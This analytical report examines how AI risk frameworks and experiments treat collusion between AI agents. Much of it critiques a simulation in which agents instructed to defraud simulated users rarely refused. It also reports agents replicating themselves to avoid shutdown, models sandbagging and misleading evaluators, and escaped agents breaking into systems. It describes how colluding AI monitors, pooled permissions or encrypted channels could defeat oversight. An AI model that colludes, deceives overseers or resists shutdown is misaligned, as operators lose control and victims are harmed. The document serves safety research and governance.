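The summary table of the July 2025 report lists collusion's zone as "N/A". Shanghai AI Lab explains in a footnote that collusion is a systemic risk, which can't be assessed only by looking at how capability relates to risk. It follows from the definition of systemic risk that the damage colluding agents do also depends on people and institutions. For example, the same agents will steal more where platforms rarely check identities and banks are slow to stop payments.

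This is also true of the areas that did get a zone. Persuasion, for example, depends on who is listening, what they already believe and whether they can check what they hear. The lab still measured how far models changed opinions and put most models in the yellow zone.

Self-replication is a clearer case, because Shanghai AI Lab's own experiments show that the environment influences it. The lab told agents to keep an online service running on a computer cluster, without telling them to copy themselves. It reports that capability alone did not determine the risk, since some highly capable models never replicated unsafely while others of similar ability did. Limits on computing resources suppressed copying in some models, and a threat of shutdown could bring it back even when it was prohibited.

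In a follow-up experiment, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, so an agent could keep it running only by setting up a separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs, but in only 40% with extended reasoning. Mistral Small 3.1 started new copies in every run but never escaped, because it kept adding them to the deployment that the process was shrinking. Although these results depend heavily on the model's settings and the threat it faces, the lab had assigned zones for self-replication.

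The framework defines a red line as an outcome and a yellow line as a scenario that includes an environment and a threat source. Neither requires a capability score for a single model, so a developer could write either kind of line about a group of agents.

Tse and colleagues go further by adding a fourth dimension to the threshold, societal resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. On their account, a model crosses a threshold when environment, threat source and capability together exceed what society can absorb, so the same model may cross it in one society but not in another. They recommend an overall judgment rather than a separate test for each dimension, and they don't apply the method to collusion. But if thresholds can depend on society, the social side of collusion is not a reason to avoid setting a threshold for it.

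A better defence of the "N/A" is that the lab assigns zones to individual models, but collusion involves a group. Eighteen models can form 171 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, counting groups that include copies of the same model. A model might be harmless with its own copies and collude readily with another company's model. A green rating would mislead anyone who used the model in mixed groups. A yellow rating would be unfair to its developer if the other company's model was responsible, and the developer couldn't suspend that model.

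That is a reason to apply collusion ratings to arrangements of models rather than single models. The lab could start with copies of each model in a fixed setting, which would take 18 tests rather than 171. An arrangement might cross a yellow line if its reviewer, at an audit rate of one in a hundred, passes faulty work from its usual writer at least five percentage points more often than faulty work from a stranger. People would disagree about the five-point threshold, and the result would hold only for that setting. But a developer would know in advance which result called for stronger safeguards. Without a line, the falling safety scores for collusion don't trigger any prescribed response.

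### Versions 1.5 and 2.0

Version 1.5 of the technical report, dated 15 February 2026, covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Shanghai AI Lab kept collusion in its table of risks with the same description, but the table no longer shows zones for any area. The new assessments cover cyber offense, persuasion, deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI R&D and self-replication. They omit collusion as well as biological and chemical risks, which, unlike collusion, had a provisional rating from 2025.

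The change log lists new experiments and findings for the five areas and gives no reason for leaving out the other two. In its post about the new version, AI45Lab calls the five areas critical and doesn't mention collusion. The lab may have lacked time or new material, or may have thought the risk too hard to assess with its existing method, but the log contains no evidence for one explanation over the others.

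The omission is surprising because the lab gives the spread of autonomous agents as one of four reasons for the update. It also studied agents that interact with one another, but covered this work under uncontrolled AI R&D. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent's core instructions in a file the agent can edit. After they read posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, some rewrote their instructions.

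To see whether this made agents less safe, the lab gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. Fewer attacks succeeded than before on all four models. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B and from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The lab attributes the drop to people's influence on what appeared on the network, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness.

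Posts on a shared network can therefore change how an agent behaves later, in this case for the better. A proposal to collude could spread the same way. But the lab tested each model alone against outside attackers, so these results cannot show whether the agents would have acted together against the people they worked for.

The framework has since reached version 2.0. According to Tse and colleagues, it specifies red lines for cyber offense, biological risks, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Their list includes neither collusion nor systemic risks in general, so the revision does not appear to have added the missing threshold.

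Tse and colleagues leave loss-of-control and systemic risks out of their guidance for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes these risks worse. They promise to add them if such evidence appears. There is at least one reason to expect that releasing the weights would increase the risk of collusion. A company that runs its model on its own servers can look for groups of accounts whose agents act in concert. Once anyone can download the model, the company can't monitor the copies that others run, as Tse and colleagues explain when they discuss misuse.

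Concordia AI's regular monitoring has a similar gap. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes its platform, which tracks models from 15 developers and started with a report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Scheming fits naturally under loss of control, but collusion would be covered only if it were treated as a form of loss of control. The framework's two technical reports give collusion results only for models that were available by 10 July 2025.

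### Whether the two risks are separable

Agents can collude without scheming. Agents that carry out a fraudster's plan collude against the platform and its users, but each is doing what its operator asked. The reviewer that passes faulty work for points isn't scheming either if it openly pursues the reward the company gave it, even a badly chosen one. A model that sandbags alone is scheming without colluding. Both risks occur together if, for instance, a model hides its ability in a test and a copy of it, acting as the grader, recognizes this and certifies that the model tried its best.

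Testing one model can't show how often two would act together. Suppose a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, in 10% of runs. Two copies taking the same test would both sandbag in 1% of runs if they decided independently, in 10% if they always made the same choice, and never if each sandbagged only when the other didn't. All three patterns are consistent with the single-model result, and the presence of a partner might also change the 10% rate.

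A result in version 1.5 makes matching behaviour more plausible. Shanghai AI Lab found that models became dishonest even in unrelated subjects when as little as 1% to 5% of their further training data was misaligned. Biased user feedback also reinforced dishonesty, and removing some of the bad examples helped only partly. Copies of a model share the same training, so such a fault would affect all of them. Ten copies could each mislead their supervisor for this reason without colluding, just as they could all overlook the same bug. But the supervisor could no longer rely on one copy to report another, and a copy looking for a partner would find nine with the same disposition.

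Secret collusion links the two areas more closely than the lab's tests do, because agents that collude secretly must hide their coordination from the people who supervise them. A model that can't maintain a false account would be bad at this, so a deception test measures one of the abilities that secret collusion needs. The test is much less informative about agents that coordinate openly in a channel nobody reads, or tacitly by watching one another, since those agents may never have to lie.

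The fraud test doesn't fill this gap, because its agents are instructed to deceive victims and it doesn't measure whether they would deceive the person instructing them. A model could score well on both tests and still work with a copy of itself to mislead the company that uses it.

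## How other Chinese and international frameworks treat collusion

At least two international documents on AI risk name collusion between AI systems: a UN agency's 2025 report and an expert consensus from July 2026. China's national framework, revised in September 2026, does not include collusion in its list of agent risks. Official guidance on groups of agents mostly concerns errors that spread from one agent to the next, which is a different problem from collusion.

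### China's national framework

China's main document on AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has published a version every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, published in September 2025. They discuss risks including weapons knowledge, job losses and the loss of human control, but not collusion. Two shorter summaries, SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, don't mention collusion either.

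Version 2.0 introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, the level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. None of these factors directly concerns whether AI systems can affect one another. Suppose one company runs 1,000 agents in isolation and another connects the same number through a shared message board. Only the second company's agents can coordinate by message, but both companies' systems could receive the same risk level unless an assessor treats the connection as part of the scenario.

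Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It has separate headings for agents and for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a robot, vehicle or other body. In a state television interview, CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained the change by saying that what agents do in virtual space now affects the physical world.

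TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists four risks under agents: misuse of an agent's identity or permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised or overloaded tools, and false, poisoned or stolen memories. All four can affect an agent working alone, and none covers an agent that secretly helps another well. If one agent persuaded another to adopt a harmful plan, an assessor might call it goal hijacking, which comes under faulty planning, but that term implies that the second agent is a victim rather than a willing partner.

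The heading on embodied AI does include a group risk, which covers warehouse robots, connected vehicles, drone swarms and production lines. Its possible causes include "emergent group behaviour" (群体行为涌现). This phrase could cover robots that learned to keep a loading bay free for one another at other robots' expense, so collusion is arguably implied. But the consequences TC260 has in mind are disorder, paralysis and chain accidents, and colluding robots might run smoothly. It is also odd that the group risk appears under robots and not under software agents, which can exchange messages at least as easily.

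Elsewhere, version 3.0 deals with deception by a single model. It warns that models may mislead evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box of examples describes models that exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores and broke into real external systems. This resembles the July intrusion into Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, which The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions, but the box doesn't name the incident. If TC260 meant that incident, it classed an attack by a group of agents as unexpected behaviour by a model and left out the agents' coordination.

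### Controls on each agent, and what they do to a group

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out how to manage agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the appendix's controls to personnel management. Each agent receives a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk operations, and its operator revokes its credentials when the agent is taken out of service. OhmyNews also notes that version 3.0 contains a case study of social platforms exclusively for agents, so its drafters were aware that agents talk to one another.

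These controls would partly help against collusion. Unique identities let an investigator work out which agents exchanged messages, and limited permissions reduce the damage a colluding agent can do. But agents can combine their permissions. If one agent can read customer records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records, neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. A company that approves sensible permissions for each agent may never have checked what any two of them can do together. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* reports that agents deemed safe have carried out cyberattacks by sharing innocuous-looking subtasks.

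Message security has a similar gap. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal analysis, draws on a list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security organization. One is insecure communication, where an attacker intercepts, forges or replays messages between agents because nobody checks who sent them. Authentication and encryption help protect against outsiders, but colluding agents are legitimate participants, so an authenticated channel would carry their messages as reliably as any others. Encryption could also make collusion harder to detect if the company's own monitors couldn't read the channel.

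The framework isn't binding. Wen described version 3.0 to CCTV News as a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 was already seeking organizations to help draft a formal standard on risk levels.

A Chinese government policy of May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, according to The Standard. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If its drafters start from the four agent risks in version 3.0, which don't include collusion, the binding rules could omit it too.

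### The Singapore Consensus and other international documents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the results of a May meeting with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The steering committee included Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, whose organizations wrote the framework that makes collusion a separate risk area. The members took part as individuals, and the consensus treats collusion differently from that framework. A companion report on agents lists ten principles and mentions collusion under the sixth, "multi-agent stability".

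The principle concerns failures that arise from interactions between agents "through coordination failures, feedback loops, and cascades". The text on this principle mentions collusion only once, when it credits the Cooperative AI Foundation with identifying "miscoordination, conflict, and collusion as three failure modes".

Collusion fits poorly under the heading of stability, because a collusive arrangement can be extremely stable. The writer and reviewer that end up with every task approved have no deadlock, no cascade of errors and no reason to change. A company that monitored only for instability would conclude that the system was working well. Some performance measures have the same problem. Casper and Mindermann quote Amazon's cloud division, which evaluates agents on communication patterns, "coordination efficiency" and the accuracy of handoffs. Two agents that colluded well might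 score highly on efficiency.

Under the principle, agent developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share context, and work out how faults could spread. Deployers, the organizations that use the agents, should test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. The principle sets no thresholds, so a deployer that tested its agents and found its reviewer favouring a particular writer would have followed the advice, but would have to decide for itself how much favouritism was too much.

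Casper and Mindermann describe several industry practices that would make collusion harder, although these practices are mostly meant to contain faults. Anthropic limits how far agents can delegate, caps how many can run at once in a session, and separates the contexts of sub-agents. The cap limits the number of possible partners in collusion, and separate contexts remove a channel they could use to coordinate. Tencent's sandbox stops agents from contaminating each other through external services. But isolation makes it harder for agents to share work.

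Google DeepMind and Microsoft each describe a risk close to collusion without using the word. Google DeepMind warns of learning agents whose behaviour becomes synchronized without explicit communication, which is how tacit collusion would look from outside. In tests of agent networks, Microsoft identified risks that include the compromise of verification mechanisms. An attacker could corrupt the verifier, or the verifier could side with the agents it checks, and each case would need a different remedy.

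The consensus mentions collusion only once, but it is also useful on AI systems that supervise other AI systems, where collusion matters most. Casper and Mindermann observe that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may make the oversight hard for people to verify, and they call for research on how to verify it. Their seventh principle requires monitoring to run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. A second copy of the same model could meet this requirement as worded, even though it would share the agent's blind spots.

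Collusion could also weaken developers' checks for deception. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an early version of the company's policy, addressed ways to detect and monitor deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. If the monitor is itself a model, the result depends on whether it reports what it detects.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists "secret collusion that distorts markets" among the new attack surfaces that appear when agents interact, along with error cascades and self-replicating "agent worms". This wording is narrower than most definitions of collusion because it requires secrecy and mentions only harm to markets. The defences listed in the same passage include cross-examination, where one agent tests another model's responses. This helps against most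 errors, but colluding agents could approve each other's answers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing those risks after release, as Casper and Mindermann note. Testing after release is particularly valuable for detecting collusion, because a model will interact with models that didn't exist when its developer tested it. Tech Policy Press considers the code a promising start on addressing interacting agents.

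The table compares the wording and what comes with it. The Shanghai framework is included for reference.

| Document | Date | Wording | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's framework | July 2025 | "Collusion" as a risk area | Fraud simulation, 2025 only | None for collusion |
| TC260's framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No collusion in the accounts by Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Geopolitechs | None reported for collusion | Five general risk levels |
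| China's agent policy, as reported by The Standard | May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Developers must improve detection of improper behaviour | None reported |
| TC260, version 3.0, agent risks | September 2026 | Collusion absent from the four risks | None in the list | None in the list |
| TC260, version 3.0, embodied AI risks | September 2026 | "Emergent group behaviour" | None in the entry | None in the entry |
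| ITU, passage on multi-agent security | 2025 | "Secret collusion that distorts markets" | None with the wording | None with the wording |
| Casper and Mindermann, sixth principle | July 2026 | "Collusion" as one of three failure modes | Deployers should test interacting agents | None |

The table leaves out the EU code, the International AI Safety Report, the Chinese industry's safety commitments, and the benchmarks and frameworks of Beijing institutes. It also leaves out Chinese developers' policies, the current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the system cards that developers publish with new models. These omitted sources may or may not cover collusion, and this section does not establish whether any developer tested copies of its model for collusion before a release in 2026.

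### A separate risk area or part of another

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes five stages of managing a risk: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An organization decides during planning how much risk it will accept, and during evaluation it compares the risk it has measured with that limit. In these terms, Shanghai AI Lab has analyzed collusion but not evaluated it, and the Singapore principle identifies collusion and recommends testing and safeguards. TC260's list of agent risks does not identify collusion.

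The main argument for treating collusion as a separate risk area is that somebody then has to test for it or explain why they haven't, because a blank row in a table of results is easy to notice. But having the category doesn't guarantee this, since Shanghai AI Lab left collusion out of its second round of tests.

One alternative is to treat collusion as a propensity. This suits developers, who already measure propensities and can change a model that behaves badly. But they would have to publish each collusion rate with the arrangement of agents that produced it.

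Testing a model together with other companies' models is even harder. Casper and Mindermann report that the Cooperative AI Foundation found that commercial sensitivities can complicate joint tests of proprietary agents. Deployers that buy from several companies can test these combinations, which is a good reason to assign them the testing, though they usually know less about the models than the developers do.

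Another option is to treat collusion as a route to a harm that already has a threshold, such as a cyberattack. Suppose a developer restricts any model that breaks into a test system in more than 5% of attempts, and its model succeeds in 2%. If ten copies each try once, independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The group therefore exceeds 5% without any coordination, even though the model passes when tested alone. If ten agents that can communicate succeed in 40% of runs, the developer can attribute roughly 22 percentage points to their interaction, provided it has held everything else constant.

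This approach focuses on serious outcomes and needs no separate threshold for collusion. It works only if the threshold for those outcomes specifies how many agents take part and how they can communicate, which a limit written for one model generally doesn't. It would also miss a reviewer that quietly passes faulty code, because each approval on its own could be far from catastrophic. A company needs a separate limit on faulty approvals to cover that case.

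A framework could combine these approaches by keeping a separate heading for collusion, so that someone has to test for it, and taking the limits for severe cases from the harms it already covers. The greater danger may be that each body works separately. Ziosi and colleagues warn that parallel efforts can duplicate work and create confusion over what applies where. A Chinese developer consulting both frameworks today would find collusion among the seven risk areas in Shanghai's but not among the four agent risks in TC260's.

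## Collusion on instruction: the Shanghai fraud simulation

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether groups of AI agents could cheat users of a simulated social network out of money. This experiment is the lab's main evidence that more capable models are more dangerous in groups. The lab gave the agents the goal of committing fraud, so the results are about what models do together when instructed.

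*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same simulation and mostly the same models to study what makes the fraud succeed and how a platform could stop it.

### The simulated platform

The simulation extends OASIS, a program in which language models play the users of a social network. At each step, a recommendation system shows every agent some posts, and the agent chooses an action such as posting, commenting or following someone. OASIS covered only public activity, so the lab added private messages and simulated money transfers.

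A standard run has 110 agents. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B plays 100 ordinary users with different ages and personalities. The model under test plays all ten fraudsters, so each result describes copies of one model working together. The lab picked 28 kinds of fraud from an existing taxonomy and prepared five posts for each, 140 in all. The fraudsters start with these posts and can then write their own.

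The fraudsters have the same platform functions as everyone else and can't change the recommendation system or read other agents' instructions. But they can recognize one another's posts and send each other private messages to ask for advice or help. All ten aim to get money from as many users as possible, and each can decide whether to cooperate with the others.

In the instructions that Ren and colleagues published, each fraudster learns that it belongs to a group, how many partners it has and how the group is doing. The researchers therefore formed the groups, and the agents only decided how closely to work together. The lab says it wanted to find out whether agents "can spontaneously form collusive groups", but "spontaneously" is too strong a word for this setup.

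### Two success rates

The lab measured success in two ways:

- The conversation rate is the share of private conversations between fraudsters and users that end in fraud.
- The victim rate is the share of the 100 users who lose money by the end of the run.

The safety score is 1 minus the victim rate, so a model whose fraudsters cheat 41 of the 100 users scores 0.59. If the fraudsters hold 20 conversations, each with a different user, and 10 succeed, the conversation rate is 50% but the victim rate is only 10%. Neither rate directly measures cooperation, since one very persuasive agent could raise both by itself.

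The table shows results for some of the 18 models. The capability score summarizes the lab's general capability tests on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model playing the fraudsters | Victim rate | Conversation rate | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.0% | 60.2% | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.0% | 64.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning | 11.0% | 76.5% | 0.82 |
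| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.0% | 45.8% | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 10.0% | 52.9% | 0.70 |
| o4-mini | 6.0% | 44.4% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 21.1% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 11.1% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.0% | 15.4% | 0.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |

DeepSeek-R1 cheated more than twice as many users as any other model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more successful per conversation but had far fewer victims. R1 cheated more users partly because its fraudsters were much more active in public. Ren and colleagues counted 396 posts and 1,548 comments by them, compared with 204 posts and 193 comments by GPT-4o's. The recommendation system favours recent posts, so constant activity kept R1's posts in view. Activity alone wasn't enough, since Qwen-2.5-72B wrote 534 posts and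 cheated two users.

Several models had victims despite a conversation rate of zero, because users sent money in response to a public post without any private conversation. DeepSeek-V3 had written the opening posts before the simulation began, so some of these victims may have little to do with the model under test. A run in which the fraudsters did nothing after the opening posts would show how many users lose money anyway. If two in 100 did, the opening posts alone would account for the weakest models' scores.

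### With and without cooperation

The most informative result comes from rerunning the simulation on DeepSeek-R1 with fraudsters that could not share information or coordinate their strategies. The victim rate fell from 41.0% to 17.0%, and the conversation rate fell from 60.2% to 35.0%. The lab kept the same models, goal and numbers of agents, so cooperation added an estimated 24 percentage points to the victim rate.

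Cooperation made a conversation about 1.7 times as likely to succeed (60.2 ÷ 35.0) and raised the number of victims 2.4-fold (41 ÷ 17). Better persuasion thus explains a large part of the increase in victims, and the rest presumably came from reaching more users. R1 cheated as many users without cooperation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with it.

Switching off cooperation stops the fraudsters both from planning together and from sharing what they have learned about users, so the comparison does not show which kind of cooperation mattered. Ten agents that shared only this information might do almost as well as ten with a common plan. The lab could test this by allowing one kind of cooperation at a time.

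The lab's published example shows signs of real planning. One R1 agent took the lead and gave its accomplices roles, and they suggested tactics in return. Ren and colleagues also tried to measure coordination. Accomplices commented on about 15% of the posts by R1's fraudsters and 9% of those by DeepSeek-V3's. In private, 41% of users heard from at least two of R1's fraudsters, compared with 6% for V3's. The researchers took the difference in private contact as a sign that R1 colluded more.

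That inference is doubtful, because R1's fraudsters contacted many more users overall (75 of the 100, compared with 16 for V3). Counting each fraudster-user pair as one contact, R1's fraudsters made at least 147. If they had picked users at random, about 43 users would have heard from two or more fraudsters, slightly more than the 41 who did. The evidence for coordination is better among the users contacted by the most fraudsters, since 12 heard from four or more, compared with about six expected by chance. V3's fraudsters made 24 contacts, and six users heard from more than one fraudster, compared with two or three expected by chance. Relative to chance, V3's contacts were therefore at least as concentrated as R1's.

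A group may also do more harm simply because it has many accounts. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, ran a related simulation of groups that spread misinformation or promoted dishonest online sellers. They varied the number of malicious agents from 1 to 100 while holding the agents' total activity constant. Larger groups got more likes, comments and reposts, although each additional agent eventually added less. The researchers think larger groups did better because their behaviour was more varied, which doesn't require any agreement between the agents. Groups without a leader also did more harm than groups that took orders from one, which the researchers again attribute to more varied behaviour.

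In the fraud simulation, a larger group was not more effective per member. The lab used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the standard run with one that had 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users:

| Size of the run | Victim rate after 50 steps | After 100 steps | Victims per fraudster after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fraudsters, 100 users | 13.0% | 18.0% | 1.80 |
| 100 fraudsters, 1,000 users | 7.4% | 16.5% | 1.65 |

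The larger group was catching up and might have overtaken the smaller one in a longer run. R1 would have been a better choice than V3 for testing whether cooperation becomes more powerful as a group grows, because V3's agents cooperated so little in public.

Ren and colleagues instead kept the number of fraudsters at ten and added users. The victim rate fell from 12.0% with 100 users to 7.5% with 200 and 1.4% with 500. They conclude that a lower share of fraudsters means less harm. But the number of victims rose from 12 to 15 before falling to 7, so the rate first fell only because there were more users.

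### How precise the numbers are

Shanghai AI Lab doesn't report repeated runs or error bars for the fraud experiment, although it ran its self-replication test ten times per model. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* also repeated its experiments ten times and gave confidence intervals. Ren and colleagues set the fraud simulation's models to a temperature of zero, so they always choose the most probable next word, and say that this makes the results reproducible. But the users' personalities and the network of who follows whom are still random, so another run could have a different outcome.

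If each user's fate were independent of the others', the standard error of the gap between 41% and 17% would be:

√(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 100 + 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.062, or about 6 percentage points.

If the users' outcomes were independent, the gap would be almost four standard errors wide and very unlikely to be chance. They are not independent, because users see many of the same posts and talk to fraudsters who share what worked on someone else. A correlation of only 0.05 between any two users in the same run would raise the standard error to about 15 points, and a 24-point gap could then plausibly be chance. The actual correlation is unknown. The size of the gap and the parallel fall in the conversation rate make a real effect likely, but ten runs with cooperation and ten without it would be much better evidence.

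Smaller differences in the main table mean very little. The two-point gap between o4-mini and GPT-4o is two users. DeepSeek-V3's victim rate varies by more than that across the two papers' tables, which list it as 11%, 12%, 13%, 15% and 18%. The length of the run explains part of this variation, since the rate rose from 13% after 50 steps to 18% after 100. It doesn't obviously explain why rates of 11%, 12% and 15% all appear with the same conversation rate of 45.8%.

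A rate of 45.8% matches 11 successes in 24 conversations, and V3's contacts with users also add up to 24. Three separate runs are unlikely to have all produced the same fraction. The researchers may have reused the conversation rate from one run or counted victims differently in different tables. Claude Sonnet 4 has a similar discrepancy. Its victim rate is 11% in the lab's report and 17% in Ren and colleagues' main table, but the safety score in their appendix again implies 11%.

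Conversation rates can be even less reliable, because some models held few conversations. Qwen3-32B's rate was 12.5% with extended reasoning and 42.9% without it, but this large difference could come from as few as one conversation in eight and three in seven. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 60.2% is more reliable, because it takes at least 83 conversations to produce a rate that rounds to that figure.

### Obedience, persuasion and collusion

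To get a high victim rate, a model has to accept the fraudulent goal, contact many users and persuade them to pay. Cooperation helps with the last two, but a model can do all three alone. The rate therefore combines willingness to obey, persuasiveness and collusion.

Outright refusal seems to have had little effect on most of the results. Ren and colleagues found that only Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time. So most models with low scores took part in the fraud, though they may have made little effort, contacted few users or been unpersuasive.

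The fraudsters succeeded much more often when they could talk longer. In conversations limited to five rounds, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each succeeded about 10% of the time. At 40 rounds, R1 reached 60.2% and Claude 76.5%, a difference that a five-round test would have missed. The simulation therefore partly measures patience in one-to-one conversation, which doesn't require accomplices.

The results depend just as much on which model plays the victims. When DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters, 11% of users lost money if Qwen-2.5-32B played the users, 4% if Qwen-2.5-72B did and 1% if V3 itself did. None of the users were human, and it's unclear whether real people would be easier or harder to cheat.

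Comparing each model's victim rate with and without cooperation would be one way to isolate the effect of collusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 17% with cooperation. If it reached 15% without cooperation, persuasion and activity would account for nearly all of its success, but if it reached only 3%, cooperation would account for most of it. Shanghai AI Lab reports this comparison only for R1, so the main table ranks models by how well they commit fraud in a group, not by how much they gain from colluding.

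The design is still useful for studying the misuse risk it imitates, because a criminal with ten copies of a model can defraud people whether the copies succeed through persuasion or teamwork. The low refusal rates are also worrying, because safety training that works when a person asks a chatbot for help with fraud apparently did not stop the same kind of model from committing fraud as an agent.

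### Whether collusion grows with capability

The July report concludes that models with stronger general capabilities have a "substantially higher propensity for successful collaboration in malicious scenarios". Ren and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that success at fraud correlates strongly with general capability but also depends on the model family and its safety training.

Ren and colleagues give capability scores for 17 of the model settings in the lab's table, and these scores correlate moderately with the lab's victim rates. The correlation is about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none, and it rises to about 0.6 without R1, the outlier. The weakest models almost never succeed, so some capability seems necessary. Beyond that point, capability is a poor predictor of success, and the correlation is close to zero among the seven settings that score at least 0.70.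 o4-mini has the highest capability score but cheated 6 users, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but cheated 5 users to Claude's 17.

The lab also warned that newer models were becoming less safe on collusion. Three of the models it tested have version dates from May 2025, and they cheated 41, 11 and 5 users. Without R1, the results would show little decline in safety. The number of victims rose from 10 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 11 with Claude Sonnet 4, both without extended reasoning.

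Even a strong correlation between capability and fraud success would show only that more capable models are better at group fraud, not that they collude better. In the written tests by Hu and colleagues, models that were better at individual tasks tended to be better at joint planning, but models with similar individual scores differed widely in planning, and further individual gains brought progressively smaller improvements in planning. This fits the fraud results if stronger models are more successful at fraud mainly because they are more persuasive on their own.

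Ren and colleagues' analysis of failures suggests something similar. They had a language model look for mistakes in 20 to 33 samples of each model's behaviour. R1 needlessly repeated steps in 9% of samples, Claude Sonnet 4 in 19%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 52%, GPT-4o in 70% and Qwen-2.5-72B in 87%. R1 may therefore have succeeded partly because it could keep track of a long task, an ability an agent also needs when it works alone.

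Groups of weak models can also do harm if the task is easier than fraud. Most of the experiments in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* used Qwen-2.5-7B, which cheated only two users in the fraud simulation. Large groups of that model still spread misinformation effectively, since making a post popular doesn't require winning anyone's trust over 40 rounds of conversation.

Neither Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 report nor Ren and colleagues' follow-up adds newer models to the simulation, but other tests of newer models give the capability claim some support. *PROVE* (2026) compares ten models in an environment where agents can collude during an ordinary task. Their collusion rates range from 14% to 85%, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful at the task, colluded in 82% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also got higher collusion scores than several small open models in a pricing experiment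 in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026). These tests differ too much from the fraud simulation for their results to be added to its table, but they suggest that better models are not becoming safer in groups by default.

### Stopping the fraud

Ren and colleagues tested three defences a platform could use: labelling fraudulent posts and chats with warnings, using a monitor to ban suspicious accounts, and encouraging users to warn one another. The table's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from runs without extended reasoning.

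| Defence | Fraudsters' model | Victim rate, before and after | Conversation rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 10% | 45.8% → 50.0% |
| Warning labels | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% → 8% | 52.9% → 46.2% |
| Banning accounts | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 3% | 45.8% → 6.7% |
| Banning accounts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% → 2% | 52.9% → 16.7% |
| All users share warnings | DeepSeek-V3 | 15% → 2% | 45.8% → 12.5% |

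Warning labels helped least, even though the simulated platform labelled every fraudulent post, which no real platform could do. Ren and colleagues call the rise in DeepSeek-V3's conversation rate "a dangerous signal" that its fraudsters had adapted to the warnings. But with about 24 conversations, the rise from 45.8% to 50.0% could be a single extra success. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* has better evidence of adaptation. After the platform labelled their posts, malicious agents wrote many more new ones and recommended doing so in their own notes.

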